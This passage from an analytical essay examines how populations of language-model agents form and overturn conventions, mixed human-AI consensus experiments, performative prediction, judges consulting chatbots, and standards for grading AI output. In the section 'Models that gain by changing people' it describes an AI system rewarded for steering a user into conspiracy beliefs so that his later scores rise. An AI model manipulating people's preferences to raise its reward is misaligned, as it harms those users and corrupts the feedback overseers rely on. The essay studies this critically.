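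Some letters won more often than others, even where single copies showed no preference at the start. The researchers traced this in a game with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin flip. It nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. But it behaved differently after two mismatches in a row:

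| First round | Second round | Letter it would switch to | How often it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M, met Q | Played Q, met M | M | 84.8% |
| Played Q, met M | Played M, met Q | Q | 45.1% |

The two rows are mirror images, so an unbiased player would have the same percentage in both. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the model chose M 56.3 percent of the time in the third round. More copies then matched on M and repeated it, so M's advantage grew. The group's bias therefore came from the individual copies. Each copy already reacted differently to M and Q, but only after certain experiences, so a test of its first choice could not detect the difference.

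Groups can even reverse the preference their members have alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a Llama model tended to choose "straight" over "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more copies tended to settle on "gay". In large enough groups that reached agreement, the same word won every time. Chance meetings decided the winner among Ana and her friends, but a large population of copies may have only one possible outcome.

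The share of committed agents needed to overturn a letter varied widely. Among 48 copies of Llama 3, a single committed agent (2 percent) was enough in one direction, while in groups of Llama 2 it could take 67 percent. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Flint and colleagues report a similar contrast in simulations based on a DeepSeek model, where 3 percent could replace one word with another but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. So how stable a convention is depends on what might replace it.

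Critics doubt that these groups are really inventing conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models a description of the game. Most identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice works well, so they may have been copying results from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models treated the game as having only one opponent. If every pair had stuck to its first match, the group would have stayed divided, and a committed minority could not have changed the others' choices.

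The reply is convincing about the biases and the reversals, which the models would not have learned from any textbook. Agreement alone is weaker evidence that groups of models work like groups of people. The dispute matters less for how AI affects human conventions, because a model that only repeats its training data can still show the same word to millions of people.

### Who talks to whom

In all these games anyone could meet anyone, whereas most people talk mainly to a few others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network. To reduce computation, they used recorded probabilities of how four models respond to each possible memory instead of running the models. In the most unequal network, about half the agents had four or five neighbours and a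 few hubs had up to 100. To overturn the convention, committed agents had to make up 3 percent of the population in the median case when placed at the hubs, compared with 16 percent when placed at random and 35 percent among the least connected.

Conventions were usually easier to overturn in networks than under free mixing, but for Llama, the stronger word in a pair was harder to replace in a sparse network.

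A popular chatbot is only partly like an extreme hub. It talks to far more people than any person could, but agents in the simulation gain by matching the hub, while a job applicant who gets a cover letter from a chatbot gains by matching what the recruiter expects. She loses nothing if she rewrites the examples the chatbot gives her.

### Matching behaviour and shared expectations

Even when everyone does the same thing, there may be no social norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that agents might cooperate because they share expectations, benefit from cooperating, or imitate one another. They had 12 copies of a model play a game in groups of four. Each agent received 10 tokens per round and could put some into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. An agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed,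 so keeping the token always earned it more.

After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. Over 20 rounds the agents' answers to each question converged, but they agreed more closely on what was typical. Agents that had given less than they called acceptable tended to give more in the next round, which suggests the answers had some connection to behaviour.

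The distinction is right, but the measurement has two weaknesses. The researchers put each agent's answers into its later prompts, and this alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. They also asked each agent what it considered acceptable, while Bicchieri's definition depends on what people believe others expect of them. The two can differ, as the example of the veil showed.

In a further test, the researchers replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers that considered half the usual contribution acceptable. When the replacement came after 20 rounds, the newcomers had almost converged with the others within five more. They made up a third of the population, a larger share than Centola's successful minorities, but they were free to adapt. A minority's size seems to matter much less when its members aren't committed.

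### People and AI agents in the same group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and models in the same game. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing one abstract shape to random partners. After each round, players saw their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. The table shows how similar the final descriptions were across the whole group, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. The figures for 3 and 12 agents are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

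| AI agents in the group | Similarity at the end | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents, though the difference could be chance |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

A few agents may have helped people to agree, while a large majority of agents drew people towards the agents' own way of describing the shape. The final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" with 18. With numbers in between, the group did not settle on either side's descriptions.

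People said afterwards that they were less willing to copy partners they took for AI, except in the group with 18 agents, where they were more willing. But people in that group also agreed less with the description they ended up using. They seem to have gone along with it because most of their partners used it.

In the version closest to a committed minority, Chen and colleagues told the 8 agents to hold on more firmly to their own descriptions. These agents then had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed even less than before. This is some evidence that a stubborn third of AI agents can prevent agreement without getting the group to adopt their descriptions. It doesn't test whether a minority can overturn a convention, because the group had none when the agents arrived. The main results also appear to come from one group per condition and one family of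 models, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Is deployed AI a committed minority?

Copies of a chatbot resemble Centola's committed players because they repeatedly make the same choice, for people who have never met. In Chen's experiment, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's were before anyone had interacted. A thousand copies of a model can easily favour the same unusual word without having agreed on it, which a thousand human writers would rarely do.

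Chatbots, however, are much easier to sway than Centola's committed players. If a user asks for a different word, the chatbot will normally use it, so it acts like a committed player only when users leave the choice to it. Developers can also change every copy at once, as happened when newer models stopped overusing "delve", whereas members of a human minority usually have to change their minds one at a time. An update could remove the pressure for a new convention overnight, or redirect it towards a different one.

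This makes speed important. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports simulations in which committed members who moved around the network overturned the convention in many settings if they had enough time. A model that its developer replaces after a year may not have enough time, unless its successor makes the same choices.

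We also don't know what share of a community AI represents. In the laboratory, when a quarter of the players are committed, they account for a quarter of everyone's encounters. Chatbots write many of the cover letters that recruiters read, but hardly any exchanges between taxi drivers and passengers in Tehran involve a chatbot, so we have to work out their share separately for each convention. Even where we know it, we can't simply compare it with the laboratory's 25 percent, which measures encounters with partners who refuse to adapt. The share of biomedical abstracts edited by a language model, for instance, measures texts that human authors chose to publish.

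Breaking a real convention can also have far worse consequences than losing 10 cents. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes how footbinding survived in rural China for centuries, despite official attempts to abolish it from 1665 onward, partly because families considered women with unbound feet less desirable as wives. Once the change began in the 1910s, it took about 30 years. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* studies some of this in the laboratory, where players must weigh the benefit of breaking a norm against the pressure to conform, but all the players are human.

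When people lose little by breaking a convention, technology may change it without a committed minority. Spanish writers preferred the spelling "sólo" ("only") for about a century, then quickly went back to "solo" in the 2010s. Ye and Zino suggest that the unaccented form may have been easier to type on American keyboards. A chatbot that makes one form easier to produce could have a similar effect.

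The evidence on people and AI together is limited. The picture-guessing game showed that a chatbot can get an individual to use its word for a mug, and Chen's experiment showed that agents can influence a convention while a group is forming it. I know of no experiment in which committed AI agents try to overturn a convention that a group of people already shares.

Researchers could run such an experiment by repeating Centola's game with models in place of the secret helpers. They could tell some groups that AI is present, penalize players in other groups for abandoning the old name, and ask players what they think the others expect. The most informative step would be to remove the models once a group had adopted the new name, and see whether people kept using it and expecting it of each other.

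## Which standard to apply when AI has changed it

If people kept using the new name after the models had left the game, a grader would have to decide whether to mark the old name wrong. The same problem could come up wherever a chatbot's habits change the convention people use to grade it.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any change in the chatbot. Suppose that 30 percent of formal emails in some profession end with "Warmly" and the rest with "Sincerely". A chatbot then starts writing 20 percent of new emails, and it ends 80 percent of its own with "Warmly". People write the other 80 percent and copy what they have seen, so they use "Warmly" as often as it appeared in the previous round. The share of all emails that end with "Warmly" is then:

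next share = 0.8 × last share + 0.2 × 0.8

Suppose a chatbot ends 80 percent of its emails with "Warmly", and the share of emails in general with that ending rises over three rounds from 30 percent to 40, 48 and then 54.4 percent. Suppose also that the grader treats the more common ending as the convention. At the start, the grader marks "Warmly" wrong, so only 20 percent of the chatbot's emails pass. Three rounds later, "Warmly" is the majority ending and 80 percent pass, although the chatbot's emails haven't changed.

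Leaving the chatbot's emails out of the count would only delay this. People's own use of "Warmly" still rises from 48 percent in the third round to 54.4 percent in the fourth, because the emails they copy include the chatbot's. If the chatbot wrote only 5 percent of emails, the change would be slower, but "Warmly" would still become the majority ending in the tenth round. Liapis and Panagopoulos make the general point that modest but steady uptake of a model's phrases can accumulate, even if nobody could notice the effect in any one period.

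The result changes if people avoid "Warmly" because it sounds like AI. In the third column of this table, they always use it a quarter less often than they saw it in the previous round. In the last column, they copy it until it passes 50 percent, and from then on use it half as often as they see it.

| Round | People copy | People always avoid it a little | People avoid it once it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
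| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| 2 | 48% | 36.4% | 48% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 38.7% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 63.6% | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Long run | 80% | 40% | 26.7% |

If people steadily avoid "Warmly", it never becomes the majority ending. If they start avoiding it late, it is correct for one round, wrong in the next, and eventually rarer than before the chatbot arrived, somewhat as "delve" fell below its expected level in podcasts. A grader who changed the answer key in the third round would have to change it back in the fourth.

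Majority use is also a crude test of a convention. Liapis and Panagopoulos list three better signs that a phrase from a model has become a norm: people correct those who depart from it, they expect one another to use it, and institutions write it into templates or style guides. Liapis and Panagopoulos know of no systematic evidence that this has happened yet. A grader who waited for these signs would change the answer key less often than one who relied on majority use.

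### Why a stable outcome may not be a good one

Computer scientists have a theory of models that change the data they have to fit. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. We can treat the chatbot's emails as a prediction too, since it was trained partly to write as people do.

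Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that result once people are using a model with those settings. Retraining picks new settings that fit the latest data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if no other available model better fits the data that results from its use, so retraining would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches such a point if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data.

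In the email example, if people simply copy, every rate of use is stable. Usage ends up at 80 percent because that is the chatbot's own rate. A chatbot that used "Warmly" 10 percent of the time would have brought usage down to 10 percent. If the developer had retrained it after the third round to match current usage, usage would have stayed at 54.4 percent. In each case, a developer who compared the chatbot with the profession would eventually find a perfect match, but that wouldn't show that "Warmly" suits a formal email or that anybody wanted the change.

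A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with biased coins whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose one kind of coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, while the model predicts 0.5 + θ, and a second kind is biased towards tails in the same way. (The formulas are theirs, but the numbers are invented.) At the stable point θ is 0.25, so the model predicts 75 percent heads for the first kind, and 75 percent of them land heads. The average squared error is 0.188. If θ is 0.33 instead, the model predicts 83 percent and only 77 percent land heads, yet the error falls to 0.183 because the exaggerated prediction makes the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict.

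Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves two results that widen this gap. One can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however those predictions affect the outcomes. But such predictions can also have the highest error of any available. Suppose people end their emails with "Warmly" exactly as often as a published forecast says they will. Forecasts of 50 percent and 100 percent would both come true, but the first would be useless for guessing how a particular email ends, while the second would always give the right answer. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) had already found cases in which methods that look for a stable point settle on the worst one.

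Minimizing error isn't a good goal for a convention either, because emails are easiest to predict when everyone writes the same thing. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. That is a reasonable aim for engineers, but it doesn't settle whether those data describe a better or worse situation. Sometimes a prediction is most useful when it turns out false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that someone will develop a medical condition in order to prevent it.

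### Models that gain by changing people

The chatbot in the email example has no incentive to make "Warmly" correct. A developer could accidentally create such an incentive by training a model to maximize its total score over a long period in which its outputs affect the people who score it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem for a single person's preferences. In its simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first theory at −100. Once he has changed, he scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is positive by the third step. Each score accurately reflects what Bob wants at that moment, so better measurement would not solve the problem.

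Training the system to maximize only its next score would remove this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gets a good score today but loses the user's trust later, and a system trained this way would not account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each rule either encourages influence the person may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

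They suggest that their model could be extended from one person to a society's changing values and norms. Conventions may be an easier case in one respect. Bob's original preferences give him a reason to object to what the system did to him, but people who used to write "Sincerely" may not mind writing "Warmly", as long as they know what others expect.

### Judges who ask a chatbot what a word means

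Courts often have to decide what a word in a contract or statute ordinarily means, which depends on how people use it. A judge who asks a chatbot what the word means is treating its answer as evidence of how people use the word, but the chatbot may also affect that usage.

Newsom (2024), a judge on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, describes asking AI chatbots what "landscaping" means in a concurring opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. One question in the case was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping under an insurance policy. Dictionaries didn't settle whether landscaping had to involve plants or be done for looks. Newsom had once regraded his own yard, which didn't improve its appearance, and he considered that landscaping. ChatGPT's definition covered practical as well as aesthetic changes, and included paths and fences.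 When asked whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT's answer was yes, and Google Bard's was that it depended on the definition. The answers did not decide the case, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment.

Newsom later thought that only the general question had been appropriate. A model might help establish how people use "landscaping", as a dictionary does, but applying the word to a particular trampoline was the judge's job. It seems right to use a model for help with the rule and leave the instance to the judge.

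His main argument for consulting models is that they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing. They are also cheaper than surveying the public, and a judge can publish the exact questions and answers, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary over another. He proposes models as only one aid among several and lists drawbacks, including invented answers and training text that leaves out people who write little online. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it described a sled but omitted the knitted cap, a meaning common in the American South.

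He wrote what he called a sequel in *United States v. Deleon* in September 2024. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024), he asked models about a multi-word phrase and repeated the question to see how much the answers varied. Repetition is a good check on whether a model is consistent, but much weaker evidence that it is right about usage, since one model can make the same mistake every time and different models often share mistakes.

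Critics have mostly raised practical objections. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a student note in a Georgetown law journal, argues that problems with current models make their widespread use for this purpose undesirable, but expects the practice to grow and recommends safeguards. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, an article for Colorado lawyers, raises concerns about accuracy, transparency, bias and privacy. Better models could meet some of these objections, but they would not remove the possibility of a feedback loop, which could work like this:

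1. A model's training leads it to favour a broad sense of "landscaping".
2. A court consults the model and adopts the broad sense.
3. Lawyers draft new policies with that ruling in mind, and people who ask chatbots about their insurance get the same definition.
4. Later models learn from the ruling, the policies and the chatbots' answers, and favour the broad sense more strongly.

Newsom considers whether someone might deliberately corrupt the training data. He answers that most models learn only from text written before a cut-off date, and that nobody could easily shift hundreds of billions of words. These are good replies to the worry about deliberate corruption, but the loop can happen without anyone intending it. A cut-off also protects a model only from text written after that date, and the next model will have a later cut-off.

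The loop would matter less if courts kept to the rule that words have the meaning they had when the parties adopted the text, which Newsom endorses. The policy in *Snell* dated from 2017, before chatbots could have affected it. Newsom would like engineers to let users limit a query to a particular period. A model trained only on text from before 2018 would be better evidence of what the *Snell* policy meant than a newer, more capable one. But for a policy written after step 3, the broad sense might be correct, because the ruling and the drafters' reliance on it would have helped to make it so.

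### How AI verdicts on conduct could affect cooperation

People also ask chatbots whether someone has behaved well. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, examine what might happen if a community adopted the chatbots' answers. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or bad reputation. Nearly all the models judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but their judgments varied on how to treat someone with a bad reputation.

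The researchers then simulated 100 agents who could help one another and who copied the strategies with the highest payoffs. Helping lowered the helper's payoff and raised the recipient's by five times as much. The table compares four norms, assuming everyone shares the same opinion of each agent. The last column shows how much agents cooperated, from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
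|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Its norm produced almost no cooperation when reputations were private, meaning that agents formed their own opinions of one another, while norms near image score sustained much more. Telling models to maximise cooperation moved all those tested towards image score, which is a good choice if reputations are private but a poor one if they are public.

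The simulation assumes that people adopt a model's verdicts, so it is not evidence that they will. It is useful to a grader because it compares norms by their effects. People who had grown up with shunning might all agree that it was wrong to help someone with a bad reputation, and a model judge trained on their verdicts would give the same verdict. This agreement would not be a reason to prefer shunning to a norm under which people help each other far more.

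### Four standards for the grader

A grader who suspects that AI has changed a convention could use the convention at the time of the output, a fixed earlier snapshot, or an estimate of what people would do without AI. The remaining option is to use the current convention but judge separately whether the change was legitimate. These options resemble rules that Carroll and colleagues considered for a single person, though the last parallel is loose:

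| Standard for the grader | Similar rule for one person | Main weakness of that rule |
|---|---|---|
| Convention at the time | Use the preferences she has at each moment | It can reward the AI for changing her |
| Earlier snapshot | Use the preferences she started with | It can lock her into them |
| Estimate without AI | Use the preferences she would have developed without AI | It gives up improvements AI could help her make |
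| Current convention and a separate judgement | Use the preferences that someone judges to be right | Someone has to choose them |

In the third round of the email example, where people copy, "Warmly" is correct by the current convention and wrong by the snapshot. It is also wrong by the estimate without AI, since usage would have stayed at 30 percent. If people had already been moving towards "Warmly" and would have reached 55 percent on their own, it would be correct by that estimate but still wrong by the snapshot.

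**The convention at the time of the output** is the natural standard for most tasks, because a convention is whatever the community now accepts. After Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, a driver who kept to the left could not have defended himself by pointing out that the government had caused the change. Someone who asks a chatbot for an email likewise needs one that suits its readers, whatever led them to expect a sign-off like "Warmly". Communities change their conventions for many reasons, including the layout of American keyboards, and graders normally apply the new convention whatever caused it.

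The drawback is that a rising score may measure the model's influence instead of its ability. Dated answer keys can separate the two if the grader keeps old outputs and marks them again. These scores are invented:

| | Marked by the 2024 key | Marked by the 2026 key |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model's answers | 60% | 70% |
| 2026 model's answers | 66% | 75% |

A developer might report an improvement from 60 to 75 percent when the new key alone adds 10 points to the old model's score. The new model is only 5 or 6 points better when both are graded with the same key. Regrading shows how much of the improvement came from the change in convention, but not why the convention changed.

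One option is to grade against a fixed snapshot of what people accepted before the model existed. The model cannot have influenced that record, so scores from different years are comparable. For some tasks the snapshot is the correct standard, as with a policy from 2017 or a citation that had to follow the twenty-first edition of the Bluebook. It is less suitable for grading current manners or vocabulary, because its answers go out of date even if AI changes nothing, and the grader will then mark a model wrong for keeping up with ordinary human change.

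Training on a snapshot doesn't stop AI from influencing people either. A chatbot that kept supplying the phrases people used in 2021 would slow changes that people were making themselves. The snapshot's date also matters a great deal, because if someone recorded Bob's preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, a system that followed them would keep him one. For vocabulary, the safest snapshots come from before ChatGPT's release. Where no such record exists, as with many unwritten rules, collecting people's judgements now is still better than waiting.

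**An estimate of usage without AI** is the only one of the four standards that tries to remove AI's effect and keep ordinary human change. The research on podcasts made such an estimate for "delve". Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest that researchers could also compare communities that adopted AI at different times or to different degrees. For example, if a phrase rose from 30 to 50 percent in offices that used chatbots heavily, and from 30 to 34 percent in similar offices that hardly used them, AI may account for 16 of the 20 points. Model updates offer another test. Han predicts that if a model is driving a change, a sudden shift in its preferences should be followed by a shift in the same direction among people.

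Raters with little exposure to AI can help in the same way, but they may be older or work in different jobs than heavy users. The grader should compare them with heavy users of similar age, occupation and region. Even raters who rarely use AI read emails from colleagues who use chatbots, so AI still influences their expectations. Comparison groups unaffected by AI will become harder to find as more people use it.

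Even a perfect estimate would describe a convention that nobody follows, which is a more serious problem with this standard than uncertainty. If everyone in the profession now expects "Warmly", an email that ends with "Sincerely" may seem cold, even though it would have seemed normal without chatbots. The estimate is good evidence about what caused a change, but a poor standard for grading.

**The current convention, with a separate judgement of the change.** The grader marks "Warmly" correct in the third round, and someone separately judges whether the change was acceptable. This avoids telling users that a form is wrong when their readers accept it, and it avoids assuming that a change is good because it has happened. It also allows different responses to changes that would look the same in a count. The Bluebook's editors openly adopted a rule on citing AI, but nobody chose "Warmly" for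 the profession, and most of its members may not know why it spread.

People will disagree about what makes a change legitimate, and asking the community doesn't fully settle the question, because its members' views may be a product of the change, as Bob's were. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict test that avoids taking sides, in which every version of the person, before and after, must consider the AI's influence at least as good as the AI doing nothing. For a convention, both people attached to the old rule and people used to the new one would have to agree. "Warmly" might pass. A CV style that spread because screening models favoured it probably would not, if it made applicants miss out on jobs for reasons employers didn't care about. The test is too strict to be the only one, because a single person who preferred the old rule could block a change that helped everyone else.

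More modest questions are easier to answer. Did people know that AI was behind the change, and could they refuse it without losing much? Did the change make them better or worse at what the convention is for, such as cooperating or understanding one another? Did the developer gain from it? A grader can report the evidence on these questions, but the people who have to live with the convention have a better claim to decide what to do about the change.

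This last standard seems the best default for conventions in current use. The snapshot and the estimate without AI are then evidence for the separate judgement, except where a law, contract or edition makes an earlier rule binding. The two judgements should also stay separate in training. A developer who lowered the score of every "Warmly" to discourage its spread would teach the reward model that the ending was incorrect, and users would get worse emails without knowing why.

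If the profession did object to "Warmly", the developer could openly set the chatbot to use it 30 percent of the time. In the version of the example where people copy, usage would drift back towards 30 percent. But the developer would also be changing how people write, so this would need the same justification as the original change.
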